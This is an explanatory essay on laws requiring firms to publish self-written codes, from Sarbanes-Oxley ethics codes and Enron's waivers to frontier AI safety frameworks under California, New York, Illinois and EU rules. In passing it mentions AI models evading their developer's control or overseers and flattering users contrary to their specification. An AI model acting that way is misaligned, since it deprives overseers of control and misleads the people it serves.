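# Laws that require firms to publish their own codes, from Sarbanes-Oxley ethics codes to AI safety frameworks

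## Laws that make firms publish their own rules

Governments have long set rules for companies, such as how steep a staircase may be or how much lead may go into petrol. Companies also have *self-written codes*, such as ethics codes and safety manuals, in which they state rules for their own conduct in their own words. Ordinarily a firm may keep its code private, and may change or ignore it without telling anyone outside.

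Some laws combine the two arrangements. A *publication mandate* is a law that requires a firm to publish the code it wrote for itself and report departures from it or changes to it, so that outsiders can compare what the firm does with what it promised. The law leaves most of the code's content to the firm.

The United States adopted a well-known mandate of this kind in 2002, when Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the collapse of Enron and other accounting scandals. Section 406 requires a company to disclose whether it has a code of ethics for its senior financial officers and, if it has none, to explain why. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, wrote the detailed rule and extended it to chief executives. It declined to dictate the text of the codes, holding that specific provisions were "best left to the company" (SEC 2003).

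Britain had tried something similar ten years earlier. In 1992 a committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury published a code of best practice for company boards, and the London Stock Exchange soon required listed companies to state whether they followed it and to give reasons where they did not. This approach is called *comply or explain*. An outside body writes the code and the firm writes only the explanations, so comply-or-explain codes are related to publication mandates but not quite the same. They are useful here because they have produced three decades of evidence about what firms write when they have to give reasons.

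The newest laws concern artificial intelligence. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). "Frontier" models are the most capable ones, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the Act as the first state statute aimed specifically at their safety and transparency. The Act requires the largest developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. New York and Illinois have since followed with similar frameworks, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice.

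### One firm and one rule

Hollin Valves, an invented manufacturer, publishes a code with a single rule: no officer may buy for the company from a business that the officer's family owns. The finance director wants to order castings from her brother's foundry. A *departure* is any case in which a firm does not follow its own code or a code it reports against, and Hollin's directors can handle this one in several ways.

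They can vote to allow the order. This is a *waiver*, the firm's permission for a named person or case to depart from the code. The rule still applies to everyone else, and Section 406 would require the company to disclose the finance director's name and the date of the waiver.

Suppose instead that the rule came from a national governance code under comply or explain. Hollin could then decline to follow it and explain in its annual report that no other foundry in the region can cast the part, and that an outside accountant checks the price each year. Hollin needs no permission for this "explained departure", and its shareholders decide whether the reason is good enough.

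The directors could also rewrite the sentence to cover only purchases above $50,000, and keep the order below that amount. Such a change to the code's text is a *revision*, and it appeals to the firm because the order then no longer departs from the code. Someone who reads only the current text would not learn that a stricter rule once applied.

The finance director might instead place the order without telling anyone. That would be a *breach*, meaning a departure from the code that the firm has neither permitted by waiver nor explained as its rules require. If the chief executive then learns of the order and does nothing for months, the SEC's rule treats the inaction as an *implicit waiver*, meaning failure to act within a reasonable time on a known material departure. Without that clause, a company could avoid ever reporting a waiver by never formally granting one.

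### Two documents that AI developers write

A *frontier AI framework* is a developer's published account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its most capable models. SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, for example because a model gave expert help with a biological weapon or evaded its developer's control. A typical commitment might be that if tests show a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer will not release it until a certain safeguard is in place.

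A *model specification* is a developer's document stating how its AI model should behave and whose instructions take priority, for example when the business running a chatbot and the person using it want different things. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are examples. SB 53 does not require one, but GovAI, an AI policy institute, notes that signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have committed to describing intended model behaviour.

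The framework governs the company's decisions about risk, and the specification describes how the model should behave. If a developer releases a model that its framework required it to hold back, people in the company made that decision, and somebody could have granted or refused a waiver. But because training shapes behaviour imperfectly, a model may flatter its users contrary to its specification without anyone having decided that it should, and this may surprise the developer.

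### Why publishing a code might improve conduct

The argument for a publication mandate rests on five premises.

1. The firm writes something with content. The usual way to fail here is *boilerplate*, standard wording, copied between firms or years, that says nothing about the particular firm.
2. The firm reports its departures.
3. Readers can see its revisions.
4. A false promise costs the firm something. In US law an obstacle is *puffery*, a statement too vague or aspirational for anyone to sue over when it proves untrue.
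5. Someone reads and acts: an investor sells, an employee complains, a regulator opens a file.

If all five premises hold, conduct should improve, since firms will often find it easier to keep a promise than to admit in public that they have broken it. But a legislator who strengthens one premise may weaken another. As the consequences of a false promise grow more serious, lawyers have more reason to draft promises too vague to be false. A firm that expects to be hurt by reporting a waiver is also more tempted to revise the rule instead, or to avoid noticing the departure.

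### Making firms plan

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) offer a theory of why a state would let firms write their own rules. They divide an organisation's work into planning, acting and producing results, and observe that a government can intervene at each stage by requiring firms to plan, prescribing a technology, or setting a limit on results. Prescribing a technology suits an industry whose firms are similar and change slowly, while a limit on results suits a harm that inspectors can measure. Where firms differ and the harm is hard to measure, both methods work poorly, and requiring a plan makes most sense because the firm knows its own operations better than the regulator does.

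One of their cases is the US Department of Agriculture's 1996 requirement that meat and poultry plants find the points where contamination can be controlled, set a limit for each point, and keep records. Inspectors do not approve a plant's plan beforehand, but they can read it and test the product. Frontier AI looks like a strong candidate for the same approach because its methods change from month to month and nobody can measure a catastrophe that has not happened.

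Coglianese and Lazer use a small model to answer whether the state should compel firms to plan, to carry out their plans, or both. In the model, C is the cost of planning, M is the firm's payoff from carrying out the plan, and E(M) is the payoff it expects before planning. P1 is the expected penalty for not planning, and P2 is the expected penalty for planning but not carrying out the plan.

- If E(M) exceeds C and M turns out positive, the firm plans and follows through without any law.
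- If E(M) is below C but M would turn out positive, a penalty for not planning is enough. In their illustration a firm sees a one-in-ten chance that planning will uncover a saving of $1 million, so E(M) is $100,000. Should the plan cost $150,000, the firm will skip it unless P1 exceeds $50,000. Once it has planned and found the saving, it needs no further push.
- If M is negative, the firm will draw up a plan and shelve it, unless P2 is larger than the loss.

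Self-written codes often fall under the last of these. Delaying a profitable model costs money, and so does turning down the brother's cheap castings. A law that compels only writing and publishing relies on embarrassment in place of P2. The legislature found, in the text of SB 53 that AGORA reproduces, that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, though not always consistently. For those companies, the duty to comply matters more than the duty to write, which adds little.

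Coglianese and Lazer also count a disclosure rule as an elementary form of management-based regulation when its purpose is to make managers more aware of what their organisation does to others. On that view, part of the benefit comes before anyone outside the organisation reads the disclosure, so the fifth premise is less essential than it looks.

### Getting someone to read

A second body of research covers what happens after information is disclosed. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) examined eighteen policies, including nutritional labels and school report cards, and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people meant to use it. In *Targeting Transparency*, Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) describe an "action cycle" that a policy must complete to succeed. People must see the information, understand it and change a choice because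 of it. The company must then notice the changed choices and respond as lawmakers hoped. Third parties can help by explaining difficult material, but they may have their own agendas.

The cycle can go wrong in unexpected ways. A hospital that has to disclose some aspects of patient safety may neglect the others, or discourage high-risk patients from coming. Disclosure can also work before the cycle is complete. Weil and colleagues report that some chemical companies reduced toxic pollution before the press and public had reacted to the figures. This is decent evidence that disclosure can help even without readers, but it comes from numbers that anyone could rank, and a code of conduct has no such numbers.

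*Transparency Policies* (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2007) lists the conditions under which disclosure suits a problem, and self-written codes meet some of them poorly. There should be an agreed measure of improvement, and readers should be able to compare firms' disclosures, which is hard when a publication mandate lets every firm choose its own words. Uneven results must also be tolerable. Congress banned leaded petrol instead of labelling it and letting drivers choose, because it would not accept that some communities would be exposed to more lead than others. An investor who dislikes a company's ethics code can sell the shares, but people cannot opt out of a catastrophe that an AI model helps to cause, so by this test SB 53 is a harder case for disclosure than Section 406.

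### "Trust but verify"

In September 2024 Newsom vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, and asked a group of experts for guidance. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), proposed an approach called "trust but verify". Developers are to be trusted because they know most about their own models, the same reasoning as in Coglianese and Lazer's theory. Bommasani and colleagues base the need for verification largely on the example of cigarette companies, which paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty even though their own research had confirmed that smoking was harmful. They conclude that transparency alone is not enough, and they want outside evaluators, legal protection for those evaluators and for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

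The report endorsed no particular bill. Three weeks later, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced amendments to SB 53 that built on the report and turned developers' voluntary commitments into legal duties. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* similarly describes the finished law as one under which companies design their risk practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies gain the power to check.

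The trusting half is the better developed of the two. Developers must report critical safety incidents and send the state summaries of certain risk assessments, which gives officials something to check against. Under the Act, large developers must also describe in their frameworks how they approach using outside evaluators, and summarise the extent of those evaluators' involvement in the transparency report for each new frontier model. Neither duty requires them to use outside evaluators. The Carnegie report concedes that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. For now, the second and fourth premises, honest reporting and consequences for false promises, depend a good deal on what officials, employees and outside researchers can find out.

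### The case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think mandated disclosure in general is a mistake. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) found several hundred disclosure statutes in just three states and surveyed the empirical studies of fields such as consumer credit and informed consent to medical treatment. They concluded that disclosure regularly fails, and that the failure is inherent because success requires "an impossibly long series of unlikely achievements". Lawmakers must pick the right information, the discloser must assemble it and present it fairly, and the recipient must read it, understand it and use it well while also facing many other disclosures. Ben-Shahar (2014) later wrote in *More Than You Wanted to Know* that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

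The five premises form a chain of this kind. If each independently had a 0.8 probability of holding, the probability that all five hold would be only about a third.

Still, most of the evidence concerns borrowers, patients and shoppers, who face an unfamiliar decision and want to get it over with. Ben-Shahar and Schneider blame the habit of relying on "unsophisticated decision makers", and they grant that the hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows seem to have led to cleaner kitchens. The likely readers of a frontier AI framework, by contrast, are journalists, safety researchers, rival developers and state officials, some of whom read such documents for a living. Eric Orts, a professor of legal studies, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* that securities disclosure may work better than consumer disclosure because accountants certify the figures, and both private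 litigants and the government can take legal action over lies. He adds that a duty to disclose may prompt a firm to review itself.

Other parts of the critique apply here with little change. Disclosure has fixed costs, which burden small firms most, though SB 53 reduces this problem by requiring frameworks only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A formally correct disclosure can also protect a firm. Ben-Shahar and Schneider point out that a court may decline to strike out an oppressive contract term because the company had disclosed it. Lawmakers who have passed a disclosure rule may also consider the job done and never take up a more effective but more contentious rule.

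The Carnegie report defends SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for stronger policies to come, but Ben-Shahar and Schneider would expect those policies not to arrive.

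## How much of the code's content the law decides

A code is useful to a reader only if it is specific. Hollin's rule is easy to check because it forbids a particular kind of purchase. A firm that wants to avoid being checked could write only that its officers "deal with conflicts of interest in an ethical manner". Whether that wording is legally sufficient depends on how much of the code's content the law fixes.

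### The definition of a code of ethics

Section 406 lets a firm adopt a code that adds little to existing law. The U.S. Code's *Code of ethics for senior financial officers* (2002) defines such a code as standards "reasonably necessary to promote" honest and ethical conduct, including in conflicts of interest; full and accurate disclosure in the company's periodic reports; and compliance with government rules. The law already required officers to follow those rules and barred them from filing false reports, so the firm has much to add only on ethical conduct.

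The SEC widened the definition in Item 406 of Regulation S-K, which lists what companies must disclose in their filings. Its version requires written standards "reasonably designed to deter wrongdoing" and extends the element on accurate disclosure to the company's other public communications. It also adds two elements: prompt internal reporting of violations to someone the code identifies, and accountability for following the code. Of the five elements, internal reporting is the easiest to check, because a reader only has to see whether the code identifies someone to receive reports.

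Some commenters on the draft rule wanted the SEC to add specific topics, such as officers' personal participation in initial public offerings and anything of value they received because of their position. The SEC refused, saying that ethics codes "do, and should, vary from company to company". It also let firms decide their own compliance procedures and sanctions, and encouraged them to write broader codes than the rule required.

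The rule covers companies that file annual reports with the SEC, including foreign ones, and took effect for fiscal years ending on or after 15 July 2003. To count, a code must apply to the chief executive, the chief financial officer and the chief accountant or controller. The company can attach it to the annual report, post it online, or promise a free copy to anyone who asks. Under this rule alone, a company can have no code if it explains why.

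The stock exchanges require the companies they list to have a code. Under rules that the SEC approved in November 2003, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) requires a code of conduct for all directors, officers and employees, and names seven topics for it, including conflicts of interest, confidentiality and fair dealing. Nasdaq requires a code that meets the Section 406 definition and includes a means of enforcement, with clear and objective standards for judging compliance. A company that reports to the SEC but has no exchange listing can still explain why it has no code instead of adopting one.

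When a requirement only names a topic, the company decides most of what its code says about it. An NYSE-listed company must have a policy on conflicts of interest, but it can decide which purchases from relatives count as conflicts.

### What companies put in their ethics codes

Once companies had published their codes, researchers could easily test the SEC's expectation that the codes would vary. Forster, Loughran and McDonald (2009), in *Commonality in Codes of Ethics*, used textual analysis to look for shared sentences in the codes of S&P 500 companies and of a separate sample of small firms. They found a substantial number, and a few codes that were essentially identical. Holder-Webb and Cohen (2012), in *The Cut and Paste Society*, examined the codes of 75 US firms in five industries and also found much common language. They worried that firms were responding to the new rules symbolically,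 with codes that had little connection to how the firms operated.

The finding of similarity is solid, but it is stronger evidence about where the wording came from than about whether it means anything. Rules against insider trading should read much the same in every code, because they rest on the same law. Forster and colleagues accept that legal writing often has to reuse wording, but they expect more originality in statements of a firm's values. That seems right, because when two firms in different industries state their core values in the same sentence, probably neither thought very hard about it.

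Large firms adapt some of their wording. Min (2023), in *Strategic Compliance*, studied how S&P 500 firms tailor their compliance policies. But tailoring doesn't guarantee meaningful content either, since a firm can loosen a standard rule as easily as tighten it, and the duty to report waivers gives it one motive to loosen it.

### SB 53 names ten topics and no thresholds

California's law reaches far fewer firms. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A developer of such a model is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new model, but only the large ones must publish a framework.

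The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten matters. Four of them concern the risks:

- defining and assessing the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
- applying mitigations, depending on what those assessments find;
- reviewing the assessments and mitigations before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house;
- managing the risks of in-house use, including a model that gets round its overseers.

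Another three cover how the developer uses third parties to assess risks and mitigations, responds to critical safety incidents, and protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The remaining three concern the framework itself: how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice, when the developer updates it, and what internal governance ensures that staff carry it out.

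The Act defines a catastrophe in some detail, but it does not specify how likely one must be before a developer has to act, which test results should cause alarm, or what the developer should do about them. A developer could meet the requirement to describe its approach to thresholds by writing that it will withhold a model if more than a fifth of untrained volunteers can complete a certain laboratory procedure with the model's help, or by writing that it weighs a range of evidence case by case.

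The second developer has arguably not done enough. The Act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols", and a statement that the company will use its judgement is hardly a protocol. California's attorney general could plausibly object to a framework that consisted of nothing else. Even if this argument is right, the developer would only have to set some threshold, and it could set one so high that no model will ever reach it.

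The legislature was much more exact about the transparency report, which must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports and its intended uses. These details are easy to supply and hard to falsify, but they reveal little about catastrophic risk. Large developers also include summaries of their risk assessments, but they carry out those assessments under their own frameworks, so a summary can be thin if the framework is. They may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as they describe and justify each redaction where they can and keep the full text for five years. A developer might therefore set a precise threshold but redact it from the published version.

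Lawmakers had considered stricter requirements. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that the bill once required large developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and, from 2030, to hire an independent auditor each year to report whether they had substantially complied with their own protocols. Legislators first removed the audits, then later replaced "specific detail" with the looser wording about approaches. The vetoed SB 1047 had gone further. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it would also have required developers to adopt safety protocols and a means of full shutdown before they began to train a model.

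### New York and Illinois

New York adopted nearly the same text through a longer process. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes with lawmakers before signing the act on 19 December 2025, and signed the amending law on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

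An unusual clause in the bill that the New York State Senate first considered in 2025 would have required a developer's safety protocol to be detailed enough for the developer or a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it. This would have dealt directly with empty codes, because developers could have chosen their own rules but would have had to write them so that others could check compliance. Hochul's complaint was about the specificity of the law itself. She objected that the bill the legislature passed would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. In response, the amendment replaced the original text with California's ten topics. Developers now know more exactly which subjects to cover, but the law does not require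 a framework that an outsider could check.

New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still differs from California's SB 53 in two ways. First, it requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, which is harder to satisfy with a statement of attitude. Second, it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write regulations and consider further publication requirements. The large developers fund the office, and California has no close equivalent. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update key definitions by rule, whereas the final version only allows the Department of Technology to recommend changes to the legislature.

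Illinois kept California's ten topics, including the verb "approaches", and restored the audit requirement. Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026, and Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of these developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the law firm Skadden. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and commission an audit begin a year later.

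Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's section on frameworks, including the duty to follow its own framework. The report must describe any material deviation and its rationale, and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

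An audit could lead developers to write more precise commitments, because an auditor cannot do much with a promise to take "appropriate measures" and may press for something measurable. It could also lead them to promise less, because they will have to publish the auditor's account of their deviations. Before 2028, no audit will show which effect is stronger.

Davis Wright Tremaine calls the state laws a de facto national standard, which fits the content of frameworks better than Levi and colleagues' description of an emerging patchwork. A developer could write one document on the ten topics and publish it in all three states, although New York's regulators might want more detail and an Illinois auditor would check whether the company had followed it.

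### The European code

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, specifies more of the substance. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act website's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the code is voluntary and that developers may show compliance with the EU's AI Act by other means. The Act's underlying duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. The Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

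Signatories with the most capable models commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework for keeping systemic risks acceptable, according to the text reproduced on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website. They must also specify their criteria for judging a risk acceptable, which SB 53 does not require. In the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often mean adopting at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. This ties the standard to the best available practice, so it should rise as methods improve without anyone rewriting the code.

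Much still depends on interpretation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has written a sample framework that marks which parts come from the Code. One provision requires a framework to contain a "high-level description" of the developer's processes for assessing and reducing risk, and METR (2025) interprets this to include how the developer will meet five further commitments. A signatory might interpret the requirement more narrowly. Still, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regards the chapter as the clearest account to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

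| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | Illinois: AI Safety Measures Act | EU Code: safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | AI Act duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Whose framework | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with revenue above $500 million | Same tests, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same tests as California | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk |
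| Fixed by the text | Ten topics | Ten topics, described "in detail" | Ten topics and an annual independent audit | A state-of-the-art framework with stated criteria for acceptable risk |
| Free | Thresholds, mitigations, whether to use outside evaluators | The same, unless regulators add rules | Thresholds, mitigations and how specific the promises are | Where acceptable risk ends; whether to sign at all |

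### What AI developers wrote

Many developers published their frameworks after promising to do so at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, is the most thorough examination of them. It scored the twelve companies that had kept the promise. Six others that had made the promise, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published a framework.

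The researchers took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment), and "we may consider" earned less than "we will". One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more reviewed everything for consistency. They published a reason for each of the 780 scores, so companies and readers can dispute any of them.

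Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. Companies scored lowest in fairly basic areas. None scored above 10% on having a process to discover kinds of risk not yet listed, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. To address the risk of losing control of a model, companies typically described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

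SB 53 would do little about several of these gaps. Its ten topics don't include a process for finding unfamiliar risks, and a developer can describe its capability thresholds without saying what probability of disaster it would accept. The Act requires developers to describe their internal governance, but not to have an internal auditor. A company could comply with SB 53 and still score close to zero on some of the criteria where the industry does worst.

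xAI's framework shows why it matters whether developers set their own thresholds. Stelling and colleagues report that the draft contained specific capability thresholds and that the final version, released in August 2025, did not. A month earlier, xAI had released its Grok 4 model, whose results on cyber evaluations exceeded the draft's thresholds.

There are several reasons to interpret the low scores cautiously. The criteria describe what mature industries do, and the researchers call them aspirational. They scored written promises, so how much and how well a company writes can make it look more or less careful than it is. A company could also earn credit for setting a threshold even if it was far too high. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Anthropic's score is for a May 2025 policy that the company replaced in February 2026. All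 the frameworks scored were written before the state laws took effect, so the study provides a baseline but cannot show how legal duties have affected the text.

In December 2025, the month before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework". Stelling and colleagues scored the company's older voluntary policy instead because it was more comprehensive. One company's choice is weak evidence, but it fits the worry that lawyers will promise less in a document the company must legally obey than its safety staff had promised in one it could change at will.

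### Copied wording can be good wording

The AI frameworks suggest that original language is a poor guide to whether a code is sincere or empty, since most developers would improve their frameworks by copying more. Stelling and colleagues calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best provision that any of the twelve companies had written on each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median. On governance, where other industries offer plenty of precedents, it would score 75%, against a median of 20%.

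Copying has other advantages. Readers can compare two codes more easily when both use the same terms, and a small firm that borrows a well-tested rule may get a better one than it would have drafted alone. SB 53 encourages convergence by requiring a framework to describe how the developer incorporates industry-consensus best practices. Some of the overlap that Forster and colleagues found may exist because firms settled on the same sentence after it had worked.

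Whether a sentence in a code is original matters less than whether a reader can describe something the firm might do that would violate it. Hollin's rule passes this test, and would still pass if every manufacturer in the country adopted it word for word. "We hold ourselves to the highest standards" fails, even if nobody has used those exact words before. On this view, the studies of ethics codes measured only something related to the problem, because they counted shared sentences. Stelling and colleagues looked for commitments, so their results, though based on subjective scores, give more reason to doubt that firms left to themselves will write something with content.

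### Between an empty code and an ordinary regulation

A legislature can respond to empty codes by fixing more of the content itself. California could forbid the release of any model that helps more than a certain share of novices with a certain dangerous task. The developer's own code would then serve no purpose, and the state would be regulating in the ordinary way. It would also need the technical knowledge to set the rules, and developers were allowed to write their own because the state lacked that knowledge. Numbers in statutes also go out of date. The threshold of 10^26 operations determines who has to publish, and if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, the law will not cover them until the legislature changes the threshold.

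At the other extreme, a law requires only that a document exist. Section 406 is near that extreme, and the three state laws are only somewhat further from it, because a list of required topics determines a document's headings more than its rules.

Rules can also regulate the form of a promise but not its substance. Nasdaq does this a little by requiring objective standards for judging compliance, and New York's original clause would have gone much further. Under such a clause, Hollin could ban family purchases above $50,000 or above $5,000, but could not ban "significant" ones. An AI developer would choose its own threshold, but would have to say how it measures that threshold and what it does when a model reaches it.

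A serious objection is that developers may not know where the threshold belongs, so a law that requires a figure may get an arbitrary one, or one so high that it never matters. Stelling and colleagues concede that discretionary language may be a pragmatic response to technical uncertainty. But a developer that is unsure of the threshold could still meet New York's clause by committing to a definite procedure, such as commissioning a named kind of test and publishing the reasons for its decision. An outsider could then check whether the developer had followed that procedure.

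Political resistance may be the bigger obstacle. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of American and foreign laws up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice passed. California and New York both began with bills that required more specific protocols, but neither kept the stronger wording. New York may still recover some of that specificity, because its regulators can write rules to implement the Act, and those rules could specify what describing a topic "in detail" involves.

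## Waivers, or permission to depart from the code

A firm can write a specific code and then excuse its executives from it. Enron's directors did this for their chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, and Congress responded with the waiver rule in Section 406. That makes the case a fair first test of the premise that firms report their departures.

### Enron's finance chief

Enron's code barred officers from owning a stake in, or sharing the profits of, any business that dealt with the company. In June 1999 Fastow, who was in charge of Enron's finances, proposed to set up, run and partly own such a business, a private investment partnership called LJM1. Its first deal would protect Enron against a fall in the price of a technology stock that the company held.

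Kenneth Lay, Enron's chief executive, approved a waiver and asked the board to ratify it. According to a U.S. Senate subcommittee's report, *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), the directors agreed at a one-hour telephone meeting that also covered a stock split, a new corporate jet and a power plant in the Middle East. They approved a second partnership that October and a third a year later, each with its own waiver. The third never became active, but the other two made hundreds of millions of dollars at Enron's expense.

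A month before the first vote, an accountant at Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, wrote "Conflicts galore" in an email to a colleague and asked why any sane director would approve the scheme. Most of the directors the subcommittee interviewed said they had trusted the controls meant to keep the deals fair. But the presentation for the first partnership listed no controls, and the one for the second listed only approval by the chief accounting officer.

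The board also missed departures from the code that it had never approved. The document offering the second partnership to investors named two more Enron finance officers as principals, and neither had a waiver. No director recalled reviewing the document, and one, Robert Belfer, had thrown away the copy he received in the mail.

Two directors told the subcommittee that they had "applied" Enron's code and had not waived it, because the code allowed an officer to hold an interest in a firm that dealt with the company. The officer first had to disclose the interest in writing to the chief executive, who then had to determine that it did not harm Enron. The subcommittee replied that all three presentations had explicitly asked the board for a waiver.

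The subcommittee was right about what the board thought it was doing, but the directors had a reasonable argument about the code's text. If a code bans something unless the chief executive approves it, doing it with that approval complies with the code. A law that requires companies to report waivers could therefore fail to cover the case that prompted it.

### What a company has to report

Section 406(b) calls for "immediate disclosure" of any change to, or waiver of, the code for senior financial officers. The SEC put this duty in Form 8-K, now under Item 5.05. US companies use that form to report important events between their regular reports. The SEC defines a waiver as the company's approval of a "material departure" from a provision of the code. The notice must describe what the waiver permits, name the person who received it, and give its date.

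The duty covers only the chief executive and the top finance and accounting officers, and only the parts of the code that address subjects in the SEC's definition of a code of ethics. The SEC set these limits so that companies would feel free to keep broader codes for everyone else.

In 2003 a company had five business days to file notice of a waiver. The SEC shortened this to four when it reorganised the form in August 2004. A company can instead post the notice on its website if it gave the address in its last annual report and said it would disclose waivers this way. Some commenters told the SEC that a website would not reach enough people, but the SEC kept the option because Congress had written it into the Act. The notice must stay online for twelve months, after which the company can take it down but must keep it for five years.

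The NYSE and Nasdaq cover more people than the SEC's rule does, requiring listed companies to disclose waivers for any director or executive officer. According to the law firm Cooley's *Nasdaq Proposes To Amend Listing Rules Regarding Waivers Of Code Of Conduct* (2023), Nasdaq companies must also give their reasons, which the SEC's rule does not require. Until September 2023, only the full board of a Nasdaq company could approve such a waiver, and a foreign company could wait until its next annual report to disclose one. Now a board committee can approve it, and foreign companies must disclose it within four business days, as American companies must.

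The clause on implicit waivers requires a company to report its own failure to act on a departure from its code, but the company decides, at least at first, whether the departure was material and how long it could reasonably wait. The clause also depends on someone telling an executive officer about the departure. At Enron, it would have done little about the two finance officers who had no waivers as long as the people who knew kept quiet.

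### One waiver among 200 firms

*Placebo Ethics* (Rodrigues and Stegemoller, 2010) is the most direct test of the rule. It examined 200 randomly chosen public companies over five years and found only one waiver disclosed under Section 406.

A low count could mean that executives were behaving well, so Rodrigues and Stegemoller checked what executives had done using disclosures under Item 404 of Regulation S-K. Item 404 requires a company to disclose its larger *related-party transactions* (deals with its own insiders) in its annual proxy statement to shareholders, whatever its code says. When a deal appeared in the proxy statement but not in any waiver notice, the reason was in the company's code.

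In 33 instances the company appeared to have broken the law, because its code covered the deal and it had reported no waiver. In another 70 the company had avoided the duty to report a waiver by having a code so weak that it did not forbid the kind of conflict that had brought down Enron. Investors therefore learned nothing from the waiver rule in 103 instances, while the rule worked in one.

These figures show that many boards let insiders do business with the company and disclosed no waiver. The shortage of waivers therefore doesn't mean that boards in general had stopped allowing conflicts once they had to announce them, though some may have. The figures are less conclusive about lawbreaking. A company might have decided that a deal was too small to be a material departure, or posted a notice online and taken it down a year later. Rodrigues and Stegemoller say only that the companies "appear"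 to have violated the rule, which is as much as a comparison of public documents can show.

Rodrigues and Stegemoller describe the companies with the 70 weak codes as "watering down" their codes, which implies that the codes were once stronger. *Disclosure of Ethics Waivers Under SOX* (2010), a post on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market replying to a draft of their article, points out that the study did not compare the codes with earlier versions, so they might have been weak before 2002. The blogger had predicted that companies would relax their codes to avoid reporting waivers, but conceded that the study did not confirm this.

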